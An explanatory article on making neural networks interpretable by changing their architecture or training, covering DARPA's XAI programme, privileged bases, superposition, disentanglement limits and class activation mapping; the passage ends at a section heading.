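# Changing a neural network's internals to make it explainable, and why the changes seldom carry over to other architectures

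## Deep explanation and the idea of changing a network to make it readable

Deep explanation makes neural networks easier to understand by changing the networks themselves. A developer uses a different kind of layer, adds a term to the training objective or alters the order of training, hoping that the numbers inside the trained network will stand for things a person can recognise. The name comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which used it in a 2016 call for research on explainable AI. The more common approach, post hoc explanation, uses a separate tool to examine a trained network without changing it.

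If a changed network actually computes its answer from readable parts, nobody has to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. But researchers design each such change for one kind of network. A layer that makes an image classifier readable may have no counterpart in a language model, and developers trained most of the language models now in use without anything like it.

### Layers, neurons and features

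A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x and computes a new list,

h = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and σ is a nonlinearity, usually a simple function that acts on each number separately. (A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.) The numbers in h are the layer's activations, a neuron is the unit that produces one of them, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the input. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. An ordinary loss counts errors and little else. Two sets of weights that make the same errors get the same score, even if one of them would make sense to a person and the other would not.

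It takes very little to make a model hard to read. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, start from a toy formula for the rent of an apartment: 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500. Anyone can see that bigger apartments cost more. Then they write a second model that goes through two intermediate quantities:

z₁ = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232
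z₂ = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500
rent = 0.2 × z₁ − 0.4 × z₂ − 125

Few readers will notice that in this second model the rent goes *down* as the apartment gets bigger. Multiplying out the brackets makes this clear, since the rent comes to −0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms + 28.6, but this works only because the toy model has no nonlinearity. With a ReLU on z₁ and z₂, each combination of active neurons has its own formula, and a real network can have millions of these formulas.

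Two architectures matter most for what follows. The first is the convolutional network, the classic design for images, which slides small grids of weights called filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and later filters take those maps as input. Pooling layers shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each patch.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers, small networks with a nonlinearity in the middle, work on each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream and add their results back into it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes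 the stream as a shared communication channel.

Networks that share a basic architecture form a model family. Besides convolutional networks and transformers, the families include state-space models, which replace attention with a compressed running summary of the text so far, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The families can overlap, since a mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer with its MLP layers split into such sub-networks.

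Researchers who study the insides of networks look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives past tense, character names and sentiment as examples. A network would be easier to read if each feature had its own neuron, but most neurons in transformers are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). This is probably because a layer stores more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Some neurons in the same layers do have a single meaning, perhaps because they represent the network's most frequent or important features.

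A circuit is a small set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation that an earlier token opened. The standard way to check a proposed circuit is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and sees what the network can no longer do. If the network still closes quotation marks after a supposed quotation neuron is ablated, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. An explanation that survives such checks has some claim to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computes and does not merely sound plausible.

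The best-known post hoc tool for this work is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats these directions only as candidates, because a sparse autoencoder can reproduce the activations well without having found the variables that the original network uses. Each candidate therefore still needs support from an ablation or some other intervention.

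### DARPA's three strategies

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals in which the term appears, describes explanations meant for an end user who has to act on a system's output. In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), David Gunning, who managed the programme, described one such user, an intelligence analyst who had to put her name on an algorithm's recommendations and would take the blame when one was wrong.

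The call was based on the premise that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides that introduced the programme to bidders, shows this as a graph, with deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. The explainability axis is labelled "notional", so the graph shows an expectation rather than measurements. DARPA wanted methods that would shift the whole curve outward, and it named three strategies for doing so.

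Deep explanation meant modifying deep learning so that networks learn more explainable features or representations. Interpretable models meant using a different kind of model, such as a list of if-then rules with probabilities attached. Model induction meant treating any existing model as a black box, varying its inputs, observing its outputs and fitting a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. DARPA recommended model induction because it could apply to almost any machine learning application. It did not claim this for deep explanation, which it thought worth funding because deep learning was prominent.

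The call lists the choices in training a network that could be changed to make it explainable: the data, the initial conditions, the layers, the loss function, regularisation (extra penalties on the weights or activations), the optimisation method and the sequence of training. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, repeats the list without the initial conditions. Nearly every alteration that researchers have tried since then changes one of these. For instance, a penalty on active neurons changes the loss, and a layer of named concepts changes the architecture.

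In 2016 this was mostly a hunch. The call says only that such choices "might be engineered" to give more explainable representations, and its examples fall short of the definition. One is the deconvolutional network, which turns the activations of a trained image network back into pictures. This is useful, but it leaves the image network unchanged.

DARPA's definition of deep explanation also includes "explanation generation facilities", such as a second deep network that learns to write explanations for the first. A group at Berkeley pursued this idea under the programme, and Gunning told TechTalks that the group's attitude was "the way out of this is more deep learning". The second network can write a fluent reason for a decision without identifying any feature of the network that made it, and it leaves that network's internals no easier to read. Gunning's 2016 slides define deep explanation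 more narrowly, as modified deep learning that learns explainable features, and only this kind changes what a researcher finds inside the network.

Some of the programme's projects fit that description. Berkeley built networks out of modules, each of which learned to recognise one concept. A team led by Raytheon BBN worked on networks whose individual neurons corresponded to concepts like wheels and handlebars, so the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. But most of the work was not deep explanation. Of the eleven teams that built systems, Gunning and Aha list three whose explainable model was simply "deep learning". The others used approaches such as causal models, probabilistic logic, and shallow models trained to mimic deep ones.

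### What the programme measured

The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of its software toolkit. Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic score can settle whether an explanation works, because an explanation is good only if it helps somebody. So the teams tested people under four conditions: the new system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and an ordinary state-of-the-art system that explains nothing. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the value of explaining, and comparing the version without explanations to the ordinary system shows how much performance the new kind of model loses.

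The teams asked users how satisfied they were, tested whether they could predict what the system would do in a new situation, scored their performance on the task, and checked whether they trusted and doubted the system at the right times. In the early rounds, the users were mostly workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk or, as Gunning put it, college sophomores.

By the end there had been 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 worked through the experiment unsupervised. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides that DARPA's Matt Turek presented in 2021, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make users do worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Letting users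 give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

Druce and colleagues' account illustrates what lay behind these averages. Their agent had learned to play the Atari game Amidar and appeared to dodge its enemies cleverly, but they could not get sensible explanations out of it. After much debugging they began to suspect the agent itself, so they removed some enemies, or marked parts of the board as already visited, and its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule to explain. Presumably no redesign for readability would have revealed one.

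The same team later had people play a small StarCraft II scenario in which they could hand half their troops to an AI. Explanations improved the players' understanding of the AI and their results, and the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. But the explanations came from a separate causal model that the team fitted to the AI's behaviour, so although the result is good evidence for explanation, it has no bearing on deep explanation.

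The same difficulty affects the programme's evidence as a whole. Turek's list of takeaways does not compare the three strategies. The experiments measured users, who worked with the network through an interface, and a good interface can help a user even if the network remains opaque. Testing whether altering a network makes its internals more readable requires examining the internals, as later researchers did.

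### Telling an alteration from a tool

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models built to be readable, gives a test for which methods count as built in, or "intrinsic". A method is intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing one of them directly changes the model's output.

A bird classifier with a strict concept bottleneck has two parts. The first, g, takes a photograph x and scores several named concepts, such as red breast, hooked beak and webbed feet, giving c = g(x). The second, f, predicts the species from those scores alone, giving y = f(c). If the network predicts "robin" and a user sets the "red breast" score to zero, the score for robin drops, provided that f gave red breasts any weight.

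A sparse autoencoder attached to an ordinary classifier fails just as clearly, because deleting it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. A researcher can change the output by editing the autoencoder's features and writing the result back into the network. But the autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the researcher is then studying a slightly different network.

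A bottleneck with a side channel is a borderline case of alteration. Strict bottlenecks tend to lose accuracy because the named concepts rarely cover everything that matters, so some designers give f a second set of numbers, z, with no assigned meaning: y = f(c, z). Suppose the score for robin is c + 9z, where c is "red breast" and both c and z run from 0 to 1. Switching off c lowers the score by as much as 1, so the readable part is on the path to the output and the network still counts as altered. However, z can contribute up to 9 of the maximum 10 points, and that contribution is unexplained.

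Gao and colleagues count such hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity to gain capability. That classification seems right, but it shows how little qualifying as intrinsic can guarantee. They describe one language model, CB-LLM, whose training tries to remove concept-related information from the side channel. This stops z from duplicating the named concepts, but z can still determine the answer through other information.

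*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. As in the survey, the variables in an explanation must belong to the computation that produces the output, but the explanation must also predict the size of an intervention's effect in advance. If Δ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ is the change the explanation implied, then |Δ − Δ̂| must stay within a fixed tolerance. The interventions must also be of a kind that training prepared the model for. This standard rules out many vague explanations, but the robin classifier would still meet the prediction requirement. According to its explanation, removing a full red breast lowers the score by 1 point, and it does. Detecting the problem requires a separate check of how much of the output the named parts account for.

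Being on the path is the easy half of the requirement, since every neuron in an ordinary transformer is on it. But ordinary neurons lack a meaning, and a well-structured architecture does not automatically give them one. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) cites a transformer that its designers derived from an optimisation problem, so that each layer has a well-defined mathematical job, such as compressing the set of tokens. The derivation does not specify what the model takes its inputs to mean. Similarly, *Sparse Transformer* notes that mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parts for each token, but the units inside the active parts remain polysemantic.

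### Recipe, weights, findings

When people say that alterations do not transfer from one model family to another, they may mean the recipe, the trained weights, or the findings. The recipe is the idea for the alteration, such as using a particular layer or adding a particular penalty. The trained weights are the result of a training run that the developer paid for. The findings are what researchers learned by studying the altered network, such as which features it has and which circuits use them.

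A method for making networks explainable can carry over to another architecture even when the trained weights and the findings do not, as happened with B-cos. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced B-cos in 2022 for computer vision. It replaces the usual multiply-and-add step with one that gives a large output only when the input and the weights point in nearly the same direction, which pushes the weights to line up with the evidence for a prediction. According to Gao and colleagues, other researchers have since adapted it to language models. The language version doesn't reuse the image networks' weights, because it starts from an ordinary pretrained language model and fine-tunes it. The findings don't carry over either, since knowing which pixels a B-cos image network relies on to recognise a bird does not show which words a B-cos language model relies on to judge a film review.

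Findings can fail to carry over even between two transformers that do the same task. Training from a different random start can put a feature in a different place, so "neuron 212 detects quotations" describes only one set of weights. A circuit found in a small altered model may not exist in a large ordinary one, so showing that both work the same way takes a separate experiment. Some researchers have tried to link the two models from the start. The survey describes 2025 work by Leo Gao and colleagues (a different Gao), who trained a sparse transformer, which has very few connections, jointly with an ordinary dense one, in which nearly all the weights are in use. Linear maps tied the two models' representations together so that features found in the sparse model could serve as labels for the dense one.

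## Why a network's design decides whether its neurons can be read

A claim like "neuron 212 detects quotations" is useful only if neuron 212 differs from an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and in some layers it does not. Whether it differs depends mainly on what the network does next with the layer's activations.

Suppose that one layer computes h = W₁x and the next computes y = W₂h, with no nonlinearity between them. Pick any invertible matrix M, replace W₁ with MW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The representation is now Mh, so the neurons' activations change, but the output does not:

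y = W₂M⁻¹MW₁x = W₂W₁x

Two networks can have the same loss even if a neuron that detects quotations in the first has no counterpart in the second, where the same information may be spread over the whole layer.

A layer's neurons are one choice of axes, or basis, for describing h. The basis is privileged if the architecture singles out those axes, so that others would not serve equally well. This usually happens because a nonlinearity σ acts on each coordinate separately. With σ between them, M⁻¹ undoes M only if σ(Mh) = Mσ(h) for every h. For a ReLU, this holds only if M reorders the neurons or rescales them by positive factors, which does not mix them.

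Suppose two neurons represent "quotation" as (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1), and we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees. Quotation becomes (0.71, 0.71) and past tense becomes (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both features. If the next step is linear, rotating back recovers the original values. But a ReLU turns (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5), an equal mix of quotation and past tense. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left (0, 1) unchanged.

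Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that later layers could not learn to compensate for a rotation in a small convolutional network that classified photographs with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same with each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

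The nonlinearity gives neurons this special status. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, but applied the nonlinearity along directions other than the neurons. One network had 48 such directions in a layer of 24 neurons. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neurons. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), compared the usual nonlinearity with a version that treats all directions alike, and also traced the clustering to the choice of function.

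Even with a privileged basis, neurons differ between networks trained from different random starts. Brown and colleagues measured this difference by training pairs of image networks and matching their neurons as well as they could. The match was far from perfect, and making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved it. It improved considerably when the second network started with two frozen blocks of layers from the first. So one way to make findings carry over between networks is to share some of the trained weights, which requires compatible architectures.

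### Which parts of a transformer have a privileged basis

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to transformers. MLP activations have a privileged basis because a nonlinearity acts on each of them. Token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network), the residual stream and the vectors inside attention layers do not. The matrices that layers use to read from and write to the residual stream can absorb any rotation of it. Attention scores come from dot products between vectors called queries and keys, and a dot product stays the same if both vectors rotate together.

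A trained transformer's residual stream can have distinctive axes even though its design favours none. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. Yet rotating the entire trained model barely changed its loss, so the finished network did not need those particular axes. The researchers suspected that Adam, the optimiser used in training, had made these axes distinctive.

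Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, which measures how the loss responds to the weight. On the first step, this makes all the updates about equally large. If two weights have the gradient (2, 1), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the problem by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 2.12), but Adam's step is still proportional to (1, 1), whereas rotating the original step would give (0, 1.41). Plain gradient descent's step does rotate with the problem, because it is always proportional to the gradient.

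Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, confirmed the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. It passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started with two transformers that gave the same outputs and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. With Adam, they diverged from the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. With gradient descent or a newer optimiser, Muon, such models continue to differ only by the rotation. Research that relies on the axes of the residual stream may therefore fail to carry over even to a model with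 an identical architecture, if it was trained with a different optimiser.

These axes match across models only slightly better than randomly rotated ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, including the state-space model Mamba. They matched each coordinate in one model with the most similar coordinate in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference appeared in every pair, and it was about as large between different architectures as between two copies of one architecture trained from different random starts. Before training, the difference was close to zero.

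The best rotation they found did far better than the original axes. So the original axes are a poor guide to what the model represents, though they are not arbitrary. The axes of convolutional networks are more informative. According to de Varda and colleagues, earlier research found that the original axes of vision networks come much closer to the best possible ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) also reports that the axes of differently designed convolutional networks agree more than expected by chance.

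### More features than neurons

A privileged basis makes it possible for each feature to have its own neuron, but there may not be enough neurons to go round. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used very small networks to investigate what happens then. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to recover the features:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

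Each feature has its own direction, a column of W. The network recovers a feature by taking the dot product of h with that direction, adding an offset and applying the ReLU. If the network represents more features than h has dimensions, the features are in superposition. Their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so each feature interferes with the readings of some others.

The simplest interesting case has three equally important features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. The best arrangement points them 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap, or dot product, of any two is −0.5. If the offsets are zero and each active feature has a strength of 1, the network recovers the following:

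| Active features | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so recovery is perfect. When A and B are both active, each comes back at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, which gives the same result as an input with no features.

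Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. A network that gives A and B an axis each and ignores C has a squared error of 1 whenever C is present, so its average error is p. The triangle has an error of 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring C. If each is present half the time, the triangle's average error is 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 for ignoring C.

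The ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the readings of −0.5 would count as errors even when A was alone, and the triangle would have the larger error at 1% too, at about 0.015. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains from superposition.

Their trained networks fit this reasoning. A network with five dimensions and 20 features that were always present kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, the network represented more of them in the same five dimensions. The researchers then added a ReLU to the compressed layer as well, which gave it a privileged basis. Common features then tended to get a neuron each, but rare features still shared neurons. A privileged basis is therefore necessary for readable neurons but doesn't guarantee them.

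Language has a huge number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people (themselves included) who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. Wide layers also make sharing cheaper. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a standard lower bound on the largest overlap among n directions in m dimensions:

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

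For three directions in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, so the triangle is as good as possible. When n is much larger than m, the bound approaches 1/√m, or about 0.016 for a layer 4,096 wide. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. In their toy models, more superposition meant a lower loss at the same width.

This implies that removing superposition should make a network worse. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations easily removes superposition but raises the loss. A language-model experiment with an activation function called SoLU supported this, since SoLU at first made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. However, Elhage and colleagues expect a *small* reduction in superposition to do little harm, because training settles at a point where slight changes in superposition barely affect the loss.

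Elhage and colleagues also observe that superposition saves neurons, whereas developers mostly pay for computation. A mixture-of-experts model can have many neurons that it seldom runs, so there is less benefit in having each neuron represent several features, and they expect such models to have less superposition. If they are right, what a model must give up to have readable neurons depends on its architecture.

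Later work has made the problem look harder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminates superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated features. To explain why, they imagine a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain of the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on the usual language-model loss therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features.

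Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. Their argument seems sound for models trained only on cross-entropy loss, but such a change might still make many more neurons readable.

Superposition also affects the connections between neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe weights that are side effects of features sharing space. They consider these weights a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example.

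### What unlabelled data cannot settle

A more general version of the rotation problem affects attempts to learn disentangled representations without labels. In these representations, each number tracks one of the independent factors that produced the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that unsupervised learning of such representations is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

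Imagine a program that draws discs, choosing each disc's size s and brightness b independently from standard bell curves. A method that sees only the pictures could describe each one by s and b. It could equally well use

u = (s − b)/√2 and v = (s + b)/√2

which is another rotation by 45 degrees. These two numbers also follow independent bell curves, and they determine the picture just as completely. Nothing in the pictures reveals that the program chose s and b.

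The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. The proof replaces each factor with its percentile, converts the percentiles to values on a bell curve, rotates these values with a matrix that has no zero entries, and reverses the two conversions. Rotation leaves the joint distribution of the bell-curve values unchanged, so the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on every old one. Infinitely many matrices work, so infinitely many mixed-up descriptions fit the data perfectly, and no method can identify the true description from the data alone.

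Disentangling may still work in practice despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption matches. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to classifiers or language models, because they learn from targets as well as inputs. But targets constrain only the output, which can leave the layers in between undetermined, as the argument with M showed.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with the same convolutional architecture throughout. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the models were. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random start. The researchers then tested whether settings that had worked well would work again. On the same dataset and by the same measure, those settings did at least as well as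 a random choice 81% of the time. On a different dataset, this fell to 59%, where a coin toss would give about 50%. The settings therefore transferred poorly between datasets even though the architecture had not changed. There was also no agreed standard of success. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, found systematic differences between the measures of disentanglement.

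The true factors can be recovered under some conditions. If they combine linearly and do not follow bell curves, independent component analysis can find them. For nonlinear combinations, Locatello and colleagues point to a 2016 result by Hyvärinen and Morioka that uses structure over time. In the disc example, suppose that size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 in one part of a video. The covariance of u and v is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the method can reject them. In 2018, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner extended this approach to use other observed variables in place of time. A researcher can also supply weak supervision, for example by grouping pictures that share a factor.

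All of these results require the assumption to be true of the data. If size and brightness vary equally throughout the video, looking at time doesn't help.

### Adding an assumption to a particular architecture

An alteration similarly adds an assumption that favours some of the networks that the ordinary loss scores equally. For example, a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute activations builds in the assumption that few features are present at once. The representation (1, 0) has a penalty of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a penalty of 1.41, so training now favours the unrotated network. Such a penalty can privilege a basis even in a layer without a nonlinearity. Labels for named concepts do this more directly, by specifying which unit should have which meaning. Some of the language models that Gao and colleagues survey rely instead on the assumption that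 different kinds of information belong in subspaces at right angles to each other.

A developer has to express the assumption through parts that the architecture has. In a convolutional network, a developer can easily require a filter's map to be active in only one region of an object, but an MLP neuron in a language model has no such map. A penalty on activations is easier to reuse because every network has activations, but its effect depends on where the developer puts it. In a transformer, a penalty on the MLP neurons does not restrict how the residual stream can be rotated.

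## Changes made to image networks

Each position in a convolutional filter's map corresponds to a region of the image. A designer can therefore work out which regions affect the network's output without knowing what any filter detects. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses this property and requires one change to the end of the network.

### Averaging the feature maps

In classifiers such as VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the last feature maps pass through several fully connected layers, whose neurons take input from every position. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average, and a single linear layer that computes the class scores from the averages.

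Let fₖ(i, j) be the activation of filter k at position (i, j), wₖ the weight that the class "cat" gives to filter k, and N the number of positions. The score for "cat" is

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j)

Nothing nonlinear stands between the two sums, so they can swap places:

S = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. Suppose there are two filters and a 2×2 grid, and "cat" gives the filters weights of 3 and −1:

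| Position | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The network computes the score from the bottom row, as 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2. Averaging M also gives 2, but M shows in addition that the top left supports "cat" and the right-hand side counts slightly against it. Stretching M to the size of the photograph turns it into a heatmap.

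In an ordinary VGG network, the score can't be written as a sum with one term per position, because each neuron in a fully connected layer mixes all the positions and then applies a ReLU. The new final layers start without trained weights, so Zhou and colleagues had to fine-tune each altered network on 1.3 million images.

Removing the fully connected layers raised VGG's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. GoogLeNet had no stack of fully connected layers to remove, but its final map was only 7×7. Removing some of its last convolutional layers enlarged the map to 14×14, which made the heatmaps much better at locating objects but raised the classification error from 31.9% to 35.0%.

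To test the heatmaps, the researchers drew a box around the largest bright region and checked it against boxes drawn by people. With five guesses per image, their best CAM network, trained without any boxes, failed on 37.1% of test images, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on annotated boxes. Averaging each map also located objects better than keeping only its largest value, though the two versions classified about equally well. When only the largest value counts, training doesn't reward a filter for finding the rest of the object.

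A class activation map shows where in an image the evidence for "cat" is, but not whether that evidence is an ear or a collar, because what each filter detects is still unknown.

### Grad-CAM and the move to transformers

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to draw similar maps without changing the network. Their method needs a weight for each filter, and in most networks no single weight connects a filter to a class. So they take the gradient of the class score with respect to the filter's activation at every position, average these gradients, and use the average as the weight:

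αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂fₖ(i, j)

The Grad-CAM heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖ fₖ), which keeps only the positive evidence. In a network with the CAM ending, the gradient for filter k is the same at every position, so averaging it over positions loses no information, and Grad-CAM draws the same map as CAM apart from the scale and the negative values. Grad-CAM also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. On an unmodified VGG-16, it placed boxes about as well as CAM, with 56.5% error for one guess and 46.4% for five, compared with CAM's 57.2% and 45.1%. Because VGG-16 didn't have to be retrained, its classification error stayed at 30.4%, compared with 33.4% for the CAM version.

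Grad-CAM is a post hoc method, so CAM's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Suppose a network has one filter, with activations of 3 at the top left and bottom right. Its final layer gives the top left a weight of 4 and the other three positions a weight of 0, so the whole score of 12 comes from the top left. But Grad-CAM weights the entire filter by the average gradient, which is 1, so it highlights both corners equally.

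In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem and proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the filters. In the example, this gives 12 for the top left and 0 for the bottom right. In their experiments, Grad-CAM often produced larger and smoother regions than the network's calculations justified. They proved that HiResCAM's maps show only locations that the network used, provided that the network ends in a single fully connected layer. This structural requirement is weaker than CAM's.

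Vision transformers cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The original design adds a class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention, and computes the class scores from this token alone. The final patch tokens have no effect on the scores, so their gradients are zero. People who apply Grad-CAM to such a network instead use the patch tokens at the input to the last block, arranged in a grid like a feature map.

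Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested how well this works. They ran 13 post hoc methods on eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. One measure was how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A stricter one was the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell on the object itself. For Grad-CAM, some of the results were:

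| Network | Design | Brightest pixel in box | Brightness on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer with a class token | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | Transformer with attention inside local windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | | about 0.6 | 0.18 |

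Grad-CAM does little better than chance on the larger network that uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. The boxes are so large that a random pixel lands in one about 60% of the time, so the perfect score on Swin-B is less impressive than it looks. Grad-CAM did transfer to ViT-B/16 by these measures, but it became less stable, with tiny changes to the input altering its heatmaps about seven times as much as on ResNet-50.

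EfficientViT has no class token, and its final layer produces a 7×7 map, so a missing grid can't explain the failure. Nishankar and colleagues attribute it to linear attention, which lets every position draw on the whole image. They found that the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much from place to place as Swin's. If their explanation is right, giving a transformer the CAM ending would not always be enough. Convolution tends to keep information near where it came from, but attention can move it across the image. The score would still be an exact sum over positions, but the top-left position might hold information about an object at the bottom right.

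The methods that did best on one network were often not the best on another. The average correlation between pairs of networks' rankings was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. The networks differed in size as well as design, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so design may not account for all of the disagreement. A method that finds the object may still be unfaithful, since the network may be relying on the background. One of the benchmark's two measures of faithfulness could not distinguish any method from the others, and the other was inconclusive.

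Controlled comparisons across architectures are rare. Among the related benchmarks they list, Nishankar and colleagues count only FunnyBirds as another, and it used synthetic images. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on CAM and its descendants and found that researchers often measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness with different protocols. Researchers also disagree about what a map should be based on in transformers. Some methods use attention weights, others propagate relevance backwards through the layers, and others train special prompts.

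### Filters that respond to one part

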